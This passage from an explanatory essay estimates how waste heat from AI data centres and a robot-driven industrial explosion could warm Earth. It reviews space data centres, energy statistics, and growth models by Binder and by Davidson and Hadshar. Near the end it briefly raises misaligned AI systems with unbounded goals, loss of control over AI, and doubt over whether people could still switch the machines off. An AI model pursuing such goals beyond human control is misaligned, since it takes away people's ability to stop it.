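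The design of SpaceX's Starmind satellites relies on this. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites with a peak power of 250 kilowatts and 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. At Saxena's figure, 250 kilowatts would need about 300 square metres. To shed peak power continuously from 110 square metres, the radiator would have to run at a little over 100 °C, which is hot for cooling computer chips. The average load is probably well below the peak, or the chips run unusually warm.

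The first Starmind satellite is due by November 2033. If SpaceX launched all one million and ran them at peak power, they would use 0.25 TW, a little over 1% of the world's present energy use. Moving one petawatt of power use off Earth would take four billion satellites.

Google's Project Suncatcher is at an earlier stage. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 and plans a year of experiments. Newcomer says it carries four of Google's AI chips, and Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin* (2026) says it can run for only 15 minutes at a time. Google has since booked launches with the rocket company Blue Origin, starting in early 2029, for satellites that each hold about as much computing as one data-centre rack. Engadget calls scaling up the cooling incredibly difficult and puts the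 price of one Falcon 9 launch at about $74 million, for a payload that would barely fill a small server room. Rocket failures can also limit launches. Saxena reports that a Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, destroying 40 satellites, and that Vulcan could stay grounded for months.

Machinery in low orbit would still add some heat to Earth. SpaceX plans to fly its satellites at altitudes of roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres, where Earth fills between a quarter and a third of the directions in which a satellite can radiate. A petawatt of machinery there could send as much as 0.3 PW of infrared to Earth, although engineers could reduce this by turning the radiators away or using higher orbits. Launching a satellite also adds heat, but only once. A large rocket burns around 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it lifts, and a satellite that used 100 watts per kilogram would use that much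 energy in about two months.

Computing is the easiest industry to move to space. Mines and smelters would need raw materials from the Moon or asteroids, and goods meant for people would still have to be brought down to Earth. The first rockets, chips and solar panels would come from factories on Earth. An economy that eventually grew mostly in space would therefore have to grow on Earth first, and how hot Earth became would depend on how large the economy there grew before launches could keep pace with growth.

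## How far is today's AI industry from the heat limit?

Apart from a few test satellites, AI systems run in data centres on the ground. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). Spread over Earth's surface, that is about 0.0001 W/m2 of heat. Including the heat from power stations might triple the figure. Even with feedbacks, 55 GW would eventually warm the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

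Human activity heats Earth by a net 2.7 W/m2 or so. Greenhouse gases alone add more than that, but particles in polluted air reflect sunlight and offset part of this heating. Earth has already warmed by more than 1 K in response and now radiates roughly half of the 2.7 W/m2 back to space. The remainder is Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet, mainly its oceans, is still gaining heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a value of 1.36 W/m2, citing work by the climatologist James Hansen.

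| Source of heat | W/m2 | Multiple of data-centre heat |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| All human energy use | 0.04 | 360 |
| Earth's energy imbalance | 1.4 | 12,500 |
| A 1 PW economy | 2 | 18,000 |
| All human effects on the climate, net of cooling by particles | 2.7 | 25,000 |

Only part of the 55 GW is for AI, and the IEA's growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much. In 2025, electricity use rose 17%, or about 70 terawatt-hours, at data centres as a whole and 50% at AI-focused centres. If use at the other centres did not shrink, AI-focused centres added at most 70 terawatt-hours. Because a 50% rise makes the increase a third of the new total, they used at most about 210 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 44% of all data-centre use. If use at the other centres grew by 10%, the AI-focused share falls to about 22%. AI-focused centres therefore probably drew between 12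 and 24 GW, although ordinary centres also run some AI.

One petawatt is about 18,000 times the power that all data centres use, or 14 doublings. At the 17% growth of 2025, their power use doubles every 4.4 years and would reach 1 PW in about 62 years. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of about 14% a year and would put 1 PW about 73 years away. If AI-focused centres kept growing at 50% a year, they would reach 1 PW in about 26 years from a starting point of 24 GW, or 28 years from 12 GW. None of these growth rates could last long without a much faster way of building power stations, so the timing depends on how much of that construction robots could take over.

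The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI's total energy use has still grown because people use it more and for more demanding tasks. AI could also raise energy use elsewhere by speeding up economic growth. In the IEA's modelling, this extra growth adds 1 to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. On today's 20 TW that would be 0.2 to 0.8 TW, several times what data centres use now but still under a thousandth of the power at which heat would start to kill on a large scale.

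Data centres warm the planet more through their carbon dioxide emissions than through their heat. The IEA projects that these emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes a year now. By a rough calculation, one year's emissions at the current rate trap about 0.0002 W/m2, twice the heat from the electricity data centres use. Each further year adds nearly as much again.

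### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu propose counting heat from AI as a tenth planetary boundary. The environmental scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced planetary boundaries in 2009 as nine limits on human pressure on Earth, covering areas such as climate change and freshwater use. Zhu and Zhu also warn that Earth will pass a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years even if its energy imbalance stays constant, and that ecological collapse will follow.

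They take the threshold to be 1.5 °C of warming since pre-industrial times and estimate that Earth is 0.3 °C short of it. From past records, they estimate that Earth gains about 4.76 × 10^23 joules for each degree it warms. The heat still to come before the threshold is therefore

0.3 × 4.76 × 10^23 ≈ 1.42 × 10^23 joules

An imbalance of 1.36 W/m2 over the whole surface supplies 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so the time left is

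(1.42 × 10^23)/(2.19 × 10^22) ≈ 6.5 years

The countdown comes from the existing greenhouse imbalance and does not include AI's heat. Zhu and Zhu describe the result as the course of events "without AI's involvement" and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Data centres released about 1.7 × 10^18 joules in 2025, and adding that amount every year would bring the deadline forward by less than five hours. At that rate, data centres alone would take about 80,000 years to supply 1.42 × 10^23 joules, even if none of the heat escaped to space.

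In one of Zhu and Zhu's scenarios, unchecked AI growth shortens the countdown to between 4 and 5 years. This would require AI to release an average of roughly 200 to 430 TW from the start, which is 10 to 20 times the power the entire world economy uses. The IEA's projection for data centres in 2030 comes to about 0.1 TW.

The countdown is also doubtful as a climate forecast. It implies warming of nearly half a degree per decade, about twice the observed rate of recent decades. Zhu and Zhu treat a constant imbalance as an ideal case, but a planet that warmed by 0.3 K would radiate about 0.4 W/m² more, so the imbalance would stay constant only if greenhouse gases kept increasing. The 1.5 °C threshold is a limit that governments agreed to aim for. The risk of large, irreversible changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, grows around that level, but climate scientists do not expect the world's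 ecosystems to collapse when Earth crosses it.

Their remedy has a related problem, because the heat it would save directly is small. They write the imbalance as the heat from the existing economy plus the heat from AI, minus the heat that AI saves by making the economy more efficient. All human energy use gives off only 0.04 W/m2, about 3% of the imbalance, so even eliminating all of that heat would hardly matter. Burning less fuel would help because it would emit less carbon dioxide. Zhu and Zhu add that AI would also have to reduce the greenhouse effect, and nearly all of the reduction in the imbalance would have to come from that.

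The earlier paper by Zhu and Zhu (2026), *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, assumes there is a maximum rate at which Earth can safely take up heat but doesn't give a number. They recommend keeping humanity's total heat output at or below its present level of about 20 TW, which is a hundredth of the power at which waste heat could begin to cause mass deaths. They count solar power as safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving, but they overlook the extra sunlight that dark panels absorb.

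It is also unclear why AI's heat needs a boundary of its own. The existing climate change boundary is 1 W/m2 of added heating from any cause, and heating from greenhouse gases passed that level decades ago. Waste heat alone would reach it at about 0.5 PW. Data centres now release about 1/9,000 of that amount.

*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) links computing to planetary boundaries through pollution. It adds data centres to World3, the computer model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. In the simulations, more data centres led to more pollution, which affected the rest of the model as expected. Because the researchers had set the variables to raise pollution, the results show that World3 can represent data centres but are not evidence of how much harm data centres do.

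### The 67-year route to boiling

Nachtrieb and Smith derive a later deadline from growth in energy demand. If demand grows at a constant rate r from a starting level D(0), then after t years it is

D(t) = D(0)e^(rt)

and it reaches any fixed limit after

t = k/r, where k = ln(limit/D(0))

For their Kelvin Limit, at which the surface reaches the boiling point of water, k is about 10. The limit is 1,000 years away at 1% annual growth and 67 years away at 15%, which they describe as "well within a single human lifetime".

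The 67-year estimate takes the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, 15% a year, and applies it to the whole world's energy use, D(0), which is 633 exajoules (633 × 10^18 joules) a year. It therefore holds only if all energy use, including steelworks, cars and home heating, starts growing at the data-centre rate now. World energy use has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate the limit is more than 450 years away.

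Data centres alone, growing at 15% a year from their 2025 level, would take about 106 years to reach the Kelvin Limit. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute 1.5% of world electricity use in 2024 to AI, but according to IEA figures, 1.5% was the share of all data centres in 2025. They also project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else by about 2050, but at the growth rates they give, this would happen in the second half of the 2050s.

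In *The Kelvin Limit*, David Rosenthal called 67 years an upper bound because heat would kill people long before Earth boiled. He also pointed out that building 15% more data centres each year takes energy on top of running them. His bound holds if the whole economy grows at 15%, in which case energy use would reach 2 PW, the power at which heat becomes deadly in the hottest regions, in about 31 years. If only data centres grow that fast, they would reach 2 PW in about 70 years. This is close to Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years only by coincidence. Their starting level is about 360 times too high for data centres and their limit is about 220 times higher than 2 PW, so the two choices nearly cancel out.

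Nachtrieb and Smith name several things that could slow AI's growth before it reaches the heat limit, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of human-written text for training. But their simulation keeps AI growing at 15% a year. They conclude that collecting solar power in space is the obvious next step. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from this, but the arithmetic is easy to check independently.

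### Warming around data centres

Data centres have almost no effect on the planet's average temperature, but they can warm the areas around them. David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University measured this around four sites near Phoenix between June and October 2025. They mounted fast temperature sensors on cars and drove upwind and downwind of each site at the same time (ASU News, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). The sites ranged from a single 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, and their cooling equipment blew out air 8 to 14 °C hotter than the surroundings.

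Air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and the largest difference was 2.2 °C. The researchers could detect the warming up to about 500 metres from a site's edge. Measuring both sides at once removes most of the effect of the weather, but streets or car parks could differ between the two sides. The evidence is also thin because it comes from only four sites in one metropolitan area. In Arizona PBS's *Debate around health impact of Phoenix data centers is heating up* (2026), Sailor called the measurements "episodic, opportunistic".

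An effect of this size is plausible. A wind of 3 metres per second carries about 90 tonnes of air each second through an area 500 metres wide and 50 metres high. A 100 MW data centre releasing all its heat into that air would warm it by about 1 °C. Farther downwind, the heat mixes upwards into much more air, and the warming soon becomes too small to measure. Sailor says even half a degree is enough to make people across a neighbourhood use more air conditioning.

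A second study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), reported a much wider effect. It used satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024. From a list of more than 11,000 data centres, the researchers selected 8,472 outside dense cities and compared each site's temperature when the centre opened with the average over the years before. After cleaning the data, they found an average rise of 2.07 °C, ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The rise was still 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres from the centres and was detectable up to 10 kilometres away, an area where 343 million people live. Fortune (2026) noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, reads the study as implicitly attributing the rise to waste heat from cooling.

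The blogger Andy Masley objects that the satellite mostly detected new buildings. Land surface temperature is the temperature of whatever is visible from above, including roofs and tarmac, which can be 20 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. Each square of the satellite data is 500 metres across, and covering a tenth of a square with surfaces that much hotter would raise its average by 2 °C, even with no computers running. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the sites with new warehouses or other buildings. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) argues more broadly against using such data to judge how much heat people in cities face.

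Masley's heat calculation is harder to rebut. He assumes that outdoor ground loses at least 10 W/m2 for each degree it warms. By that figure, keeping the ground within 4.5 kilometres of a data centre 1 °C warmer would take more than 600 MW of heat reaching the ground. Ordinary data centres use 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA, and most of their heat rises or blows away. Marinoni and colleagues also suggest that data centres might explain unusual warming of about 2 °C in the Spanish region of Aragon. If every data centre in the world stood in Aragon, their heat would average about 1.2 W/m2 there, enough by Masley's figure to warm the ground by about 0.1 °C.

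Masley could not explain why the temperature jumps in the month a data centre opens. He first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks last, but dropped roofs from the explanation after people who knew more about construction disagreed. He suspects that the opening dates are imprecise. Waste heat does not explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill a centre with servers over months or years, and the temperature should keep rising as they do. The Arizona measurements are better evidence of the effect of waste heat because they are of air temperature, but the effect extended about one-twentieth as far as in the satellite study.

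The warming near a data centre can't simply be scaled up to estimate the planet's. If 100 MW of heat spread over everything within 500 metres, it would add about 130 W/m2. In Phoenix, a flow of roughly this size went with less than 1 °C of warming because the wind kept carrying the heat away. Wind can't carry heat away from the planet as a whole, so each extra W/m2 warms it about a hundred times as much as it warms a neighbourhood. Sailor's team suggests greenbelts and better-designed cooling equipment, and a city could also require data centres to be built where few people live downwind. These measures could protect residents, but they would not reduce the heat that Earth has to radiate.

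## How quickly could an automated economy reach the heat limit?

At recent growth rates, data centres alone would take at least 26 years to reach 1 PW, and that assumes people could build power stations fast enough to supply them. Robots that built power stations, factories and more robots could expand the whole economy much faster. If machines could do every job in production using today's methods, an economy starting from today's factories could be using 10 PW after roughly 13 to 20 years. Better technology would shorten this, in principle to less than a year.

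### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which their research organisation, Forethought, published as rough work in progress.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and get live advice, while AI systems plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: a factor of about 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from office workers who move to manual work once AI does their old jobs. They round the result to a tenfold increase in physical output, which they expect within a few years, as they write in a forum summary also titled *The Industrial Explosion*. That looks too fast because the three gains count only labour. Ten times as much steel also needs something like ten times the ore, furnaces and power, which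 better advice alone would not supply.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A single robot probably could not copy itself, but a set of factories could make all its own parts and machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast such a set could double.

One way to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow is to compare the value of factories' capital with their annual output. In 2022 US manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce capital worth as much as their own. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut that time to a year or less.

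The second method estimates the doubling time from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay off a $100,000 price in five months. But new robots at that scale also need new factories, which nobody can build in weeks at a reasonable cost. The need for factories raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. Their conclusion is also imprecise, since they write "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another.

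The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines small enough to build things atom by atom or nearly so. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

Davidson and Hadshar also ask how many robots Earth could hold. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them, using 10 PW. The researcher Carl Shulman uses a similar power budget, about a million watts per person, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Davidson and Hadshar treat 10 PW as a limit on supply, but waste heat would also end human life at about that power. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours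 calls Earth's ability to release heat the toughest physical limit to engineer around, and expects it to push industry off the planet.

### What the accounts of 402 industries imply

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces these rough comparisons with a calculation from government statistics. Binder, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He assumes that AGI exists, that it can operate robots as well as it does office work, and that no other technology improves.

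He argues that robots would be cheap. A humanoid robot contains much the same kinds of parts as a car, so mass production should bring its price down to tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 robot working around the clock and replacing labor that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The statistics are input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, along with records of the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

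A one-industry example shows how such data yield a growth rate. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and power and needs k dollars of equipment, of which a share d wears out each year. What remains after replacing the materials and the worn-out equipment can go into new equipment, so the fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a − dk)/k

With a = 0.5, k = 0.8 and d = 0.1, g is 0.525 a year, and output doubles in ln 2/g, or 1.3 years. These numbers are only an illustration. The full calculation does the same for all the industries at once:

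x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A holds the materials each industry needs from the others per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g for which every industry can grow at the same rate g.

These equations have no term for workers because robots are now a kind of equipment. In today's economy, extra factories would stand idle for lack of staff, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

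Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Data for other rich countries give similar results. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the rate, and output would still double in well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so costlier ore would not slow growth much.

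Energy is a bigger constraint. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and coal and gas would do too much damage to the climate long before they ran out. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, the economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. That suits a question about heat, because furnaces, motors and computers give off heat whatever price their products sell for. A greater weakness is that the calculation assumes doubling every input doubles every output, while the tables describe an economy of only one size. Reaching 10 PW would mean applying this assumption to an economy 500 times larger, with no allowance for running out of sites. Binder expects his assumption that technology stays fixed to fail within a few doublings, though he thinks better technology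 would speed up growth.

### Getting there from today's factories

An economy that already has the right mix of industries would double every year. Today's economy produces too many services and consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. The second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to shift to the right mix.

It begins with a simple case. Investors put a fixed share f of today's output into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. If producing a dollar a year takes k dollars of capital, the robot economy matches the existing one after

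t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

If investors diverted 13% of American output, roughly the share that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, total output would double in about five years. If they diverted only 0.1%, it would double in about twelve. The share has so little effect because the doubling time depends on its logarithm, so a fairly small group of investors could start the process.

The fuller model covers 71 industry groups and calculates the fastest growth possible without ever lowering anyone's consumption. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With a half-year construction delay, utilities take about four years to double and about two more to double again. After that, they double nearly as fast as the tables allow. In the model,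 the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight.

The four-year figure assumes that factories run day and night from the start and that investors immediately redirect their money towards growth. But the economy would probably have begun to shift towards machinery and power before AI could do everything. Binder finds that utilities would double within seven years even if people saved only 30% of output and construction took a year.

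### Older methods and the drag of construction

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers choose different methods, so long as someone has used them before. Automated factories would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner, since lasting 30 years adds little to a machine's value in an economy that doubles every year. Producers could also return to labour-intensive methods. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needs less capital per tonne, and robots would make the extra labour cheap. When Binder's model could pick the best method for each product from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, growth sped up considerably. His central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

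Construction delays prevent larger gains. Suppose capital would grow at the rate r if it came into use at once, but each new piece takes L years to build. The growth rate then satisfies

g = r e^(−gL)

With r = 1 and a half-year construction delay, the growth rate g is 0.70, less than a third lower than it would be without the delay. With the same delay, making equipment ten times as productive (r = 10) raises g only to 2.65, less than a fourfold increase, because most of the economy is then under construction at any given time. To double every few weeks, an economy would need shorter construction times as well as more productive equipment.

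### How fast could solar power copy itself?

The energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Panels that used all their energy to make more panels could then grow in number by at most a tenth each day, doubling in about seven days. An economy that runs on these panels cannot keep growing faster than this, even if nothing else limits its growth.

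Today's solar industry is far slower. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 2017 tables to trace the inputs to utility-scale solar panels back through their supply chains, and calculates a payback time of 1.6 years. Most of the material in a silicon panel is there to help it last decades outdoors, which a fast-growing economy would not need.

Binder therefore designed the lightest system he could that would work for one year. The panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, held down with steel staples. Inside it are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average at a sunny site, so the film generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium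 lines carry it away. The lines take more energy to make than the film, and a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres needs 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

Somebody also has to build the factories. If the economy grows at the rate g per day, its average factory is only 1/g days old and has had little time to earn back the energy spent on it. For the 1,000-kilometre system, this lengthens the payback time to 10.4 + 154g days. Since g can be at most one divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth solves

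154g² + 10.4g = 1

which gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise this to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to twelve days of delay between each step of the supply chain and the next, Binder finds that the fastest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

These figures show how fast energy supply could grow, which is only an upper limit on how fast the whole economy could grow. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to copy quickly because their supply chains are longer. In his table, even free energy raises the growth rate in the 2017 accounts only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. For the economy to double in weeks, nearly every other industry would have to improve as much as solar power.

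The design is also untested. Binder worked it out with the help of an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and it relies on a battery catalyst that nobody has run for more than hundreds of hours. The film needs caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 TW. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks films without caesium should be possible. He also says that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but his table implies an earlier one. A 1 PW system would use 884 million tonnes of copper, about 90% of world reserves, and the larger identified resource would run out at about 1.7 PW. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, but would add some weight and bulk.

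### From 20 TW to 10 PW

Energy use has to grow 50-fold (5.6 doublings) to go from 20 TW to 1 PW, and 500-fold (9 doublings) to reach 10 PW. The table shows how long this would take at several growth rates. The last two rows start with the four-year and two-year doublings of Binder's transition.

| Growth of energy use | Time to 1 PW | Time to 2 PW | Time to 10 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, about the average since 1964 | 200 years | 230 years | 310 years |
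| Doubling every two years | 11 years | 13 years | 18 years |
| Doubling every year | 5.6 years | 6.6 years | 9 years |
| Doubling every month | 5.6 months | 6.6 months | 9 months |
| Binder's transition, then every year | 10 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| Binder's transition, then every two years | 13 years | 15 years | 20 years |

At 2 PW, heat would start to become deadly in the hottest regions. If the economy then grew 2% a year, people would have about 80 years before it reached 10 PW. If it doubled every year, they would have a little over two years, and if it doubled every month, about ten weeks.

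The last two rows extrapolate from Binder's model, which describes the United States. If the explosion began there alone, it would start from about 3 TW, and reaching any of these levels would take 2.7 more doublings. Solar power would also delay the heat by about one doubling, because electric machines waste less energy than engines and boilers. At 40 watts per square metre, panels on all of Earth's land would deliver only 6 PW, so going from there to 10 PW would need fission or fusion.

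Learning could shorten these times, because production tends to get cheaper each time industry's cumulative output doubles. Forethought cites evidence that costs halve after about three doublings for the economy as a whole, and allows a range of one to five for robots. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the economy would reach 10 PW in just over five years instead of nine. It would take seven years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, and two years if it halved after every doubling.

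Davidson and Hadshar project much faster growth from the same curves, with the number of robots doubling in days or even hours by the time they fill the Earth. Their projection starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, which leaves room for about 30 doublings. Mines, smelters and power stations are already large and could double only about nine times before reaching 10 PW, so they would have far less room to improve through experience. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that such capital could slow the growth in robots.

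### What could slow or stop the growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine arguments against such growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. Each applies a little differently to the question of heat.

Some tasks may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links" because the tasks that improve slowest limit total output. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining tasks become automated each year. At that rate, half would remain after 34 years. Growth eventually explodes in their baseline forecast too, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060. Binder assumes full automation from the start, so the main disagreement is about how soon AI can do everything and much less about what happens afterwards.

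Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. But 20-fold growth would raise energy use only to 400 TW. People could be doing no more than one task in 100 by the time energy use reached 2 PW, and no more than one in 500 at 10 PW. If people still had to do even a small share of tasks, the economy could therefore grow many times over and still stay below the heat limit.

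Binder thinks regulation would slow the growth but could hardly stop it, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. Shulman makes a similar point, with the United Arab Emirates as an example of a place that might welcome what others ban. That argument works for the early doublings, but an economy of petawatts has to spread across continents or seas, so it would need the consent of many governments or the power to ignore them. Solar panels over the entire Emirates would deliver about 3 TW at Binder's 40 watts per square metre. Reactors could produce more, but 1 PW of heat released there would come to about 12,000 W/m2, some fifty times the sunlight that Earth absorbs on average.

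Voters could also intervene. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that people would be furious at being shut out of a booming economy and might stop the boom before it arrived. The essay is about jobs, but this anger would come years before anyone noticed the heat, so it might limit the warming more than concern about the climate would.

Demand might run out before the economy reaches the heat limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ten times today's energy use is 200 TW, which would eventually warm the planet by about 0.3 K. A 10 PW economy uses over a megawatt per person, more than 100 times what the average American uses now. People might use some of that for things like the custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care Binder mentions, but most of it would need another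 motive. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. Such an arms race has no natural stopping point, and the goals of misaligned AI systems might not either. Ordinary consumption alone therefore seems unlikely to bring the economy to the heat limit, and most of the growth would have to come from rivalry or loss of control over AI.

These timelines all start when machines can do every job in production, and that may also take a long time. Binder says current systems "are not close to AGI", calls today's agents clumsy, and says he has failed to automate his own job. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to take longer to automate than office work, because it is more varied and there is less data to train on. Binder is more optimistic about physical work, pointing out that remote-controlled manipulators have done skilled work since the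 late 1940s, with people supplying the intelligence. He considers a few years' delay in adoption small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. A later start would give people more time to prepare but would not slow the doublings once they began.

Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, fairly commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The input-output work makes it hard to argue that a lack of steel or power would hold growth to a few per cent a year under full automation. But it doesn't estimate how likely full automation is, or how likely people would be to let the growth continue through nine doublings.

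### How long the oceans would hide the heat

The ocean delays warming by absorbing heat, and this delay matters more the faster the economy grows. Machines releasing 10 PW would at first heat the top 70 metres of the ocean by about 3 K a year. If all of that heat stayed in the air, the atmosphere would warm by 1 K every six days.

A simple equation gives the size of the lag. Let T be the warming, P the waste heat, C the heat needed to warm the top 70 metres of sea by 1 K (about 10^23 joules), and b the extra heat Earth sheds for each degree (0.66 PW, with feedbacks):

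C dT/dt = P − bT

This has the same form as the equation for the stressor in the model of a polluter and its neighbour. If P stays constant, T settles at P/b, and C/b, which is about five years, sets how quickly it gets there. If P grows exponentially at the rate g, the warming at any moment is

T = (P/b)/(1 + gC/b)

| Growth of energy use | Share of eventual warming already felt | Warming on reaching 10 PW |
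|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 91% | 14 K |
| Doubling every two years | 37% | 5.6 K |
| Doubling every year | 23% | 3.4 K |
| Doubling every month | 2% | 0.4 K |

By this rule, 10 PW would eventually warm the surface by about 15 K, though that figure is probably too low. The lag is also approximate, because water below 70 metres would absorb some heat and slow the surface warming further.

If the economy doubled every year, the ocean would delay any given temperature by about two years, so the hottest regions would pass the survival limit when the economy was near 10 PW instead of 2 PW. Even if growth then stopped, warming would reach 12 K about six years later, making most places where people now live too hot to survive in. A government that waited for dangerous heat before acting would therefore face an economy several times too large. If the economy doubled every month, there would be almost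 no warning from temperature, and people would have to judge the danger from the number of power stations.

Warming from waste heat would fade faster than warming from carbon dioxide. If the machines stopped, the waste heat would stop the same day, and the surface would lose most of the extra warmth within a decade. The benefit depends on whether people could still switch the machines off.

### Would the oceans boil?

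People sometimes say that an AI-run economy would "boil the oceans", but an economy using 100 PW would take about 170 years to heat them to 100 °C, even if no heat escaped to space. That is 5,000 times today's energy use and more than four-fifths of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water at an average temperature of about 4 °C, and heating all of it to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10^26 joules. At 10 PW, this would take about 1,700 years.

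An automated economy could reach the heat limit quickly only if it kept doubling. If it doubled every year from today's level, it would release enough heat to bring the sea to boiling point in about 19 years. By then it would be using around 12,000 PW, roughly 70 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and nearly all of that energy would have to come from fusion.

People would die long before this, because land and air heat up much faster than deep water. Greenhouse gases have warmed land about one and a half times as much as the planet as a whole, and most of the machines would stand on land. If 10 PW of machinery stood entirely on land, it would release 67 W/m2 there, more than a quarter of the sunlight Earth absorbs per square metre on average. While the deep sea was still cold, within about a decade of the economy reaching that size, most inhabited land would become too hot for anyone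 without artificial cooling.

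## Would land, food, water or air fail people before the heat did?

An economy growing towards 10 PW would need land for its power stations and factories, and probably water to cool them. It would produce poisons as well as heat. If it ran on solar panels, it would start taking farmland at somewhat under 1 PW, before heat killed people on a large scale. If it ran on fission or fusion, heat would probably harm people first. In both cases, many people could go hungry much earlier because they could no longer afford food.

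### Panels on farmland

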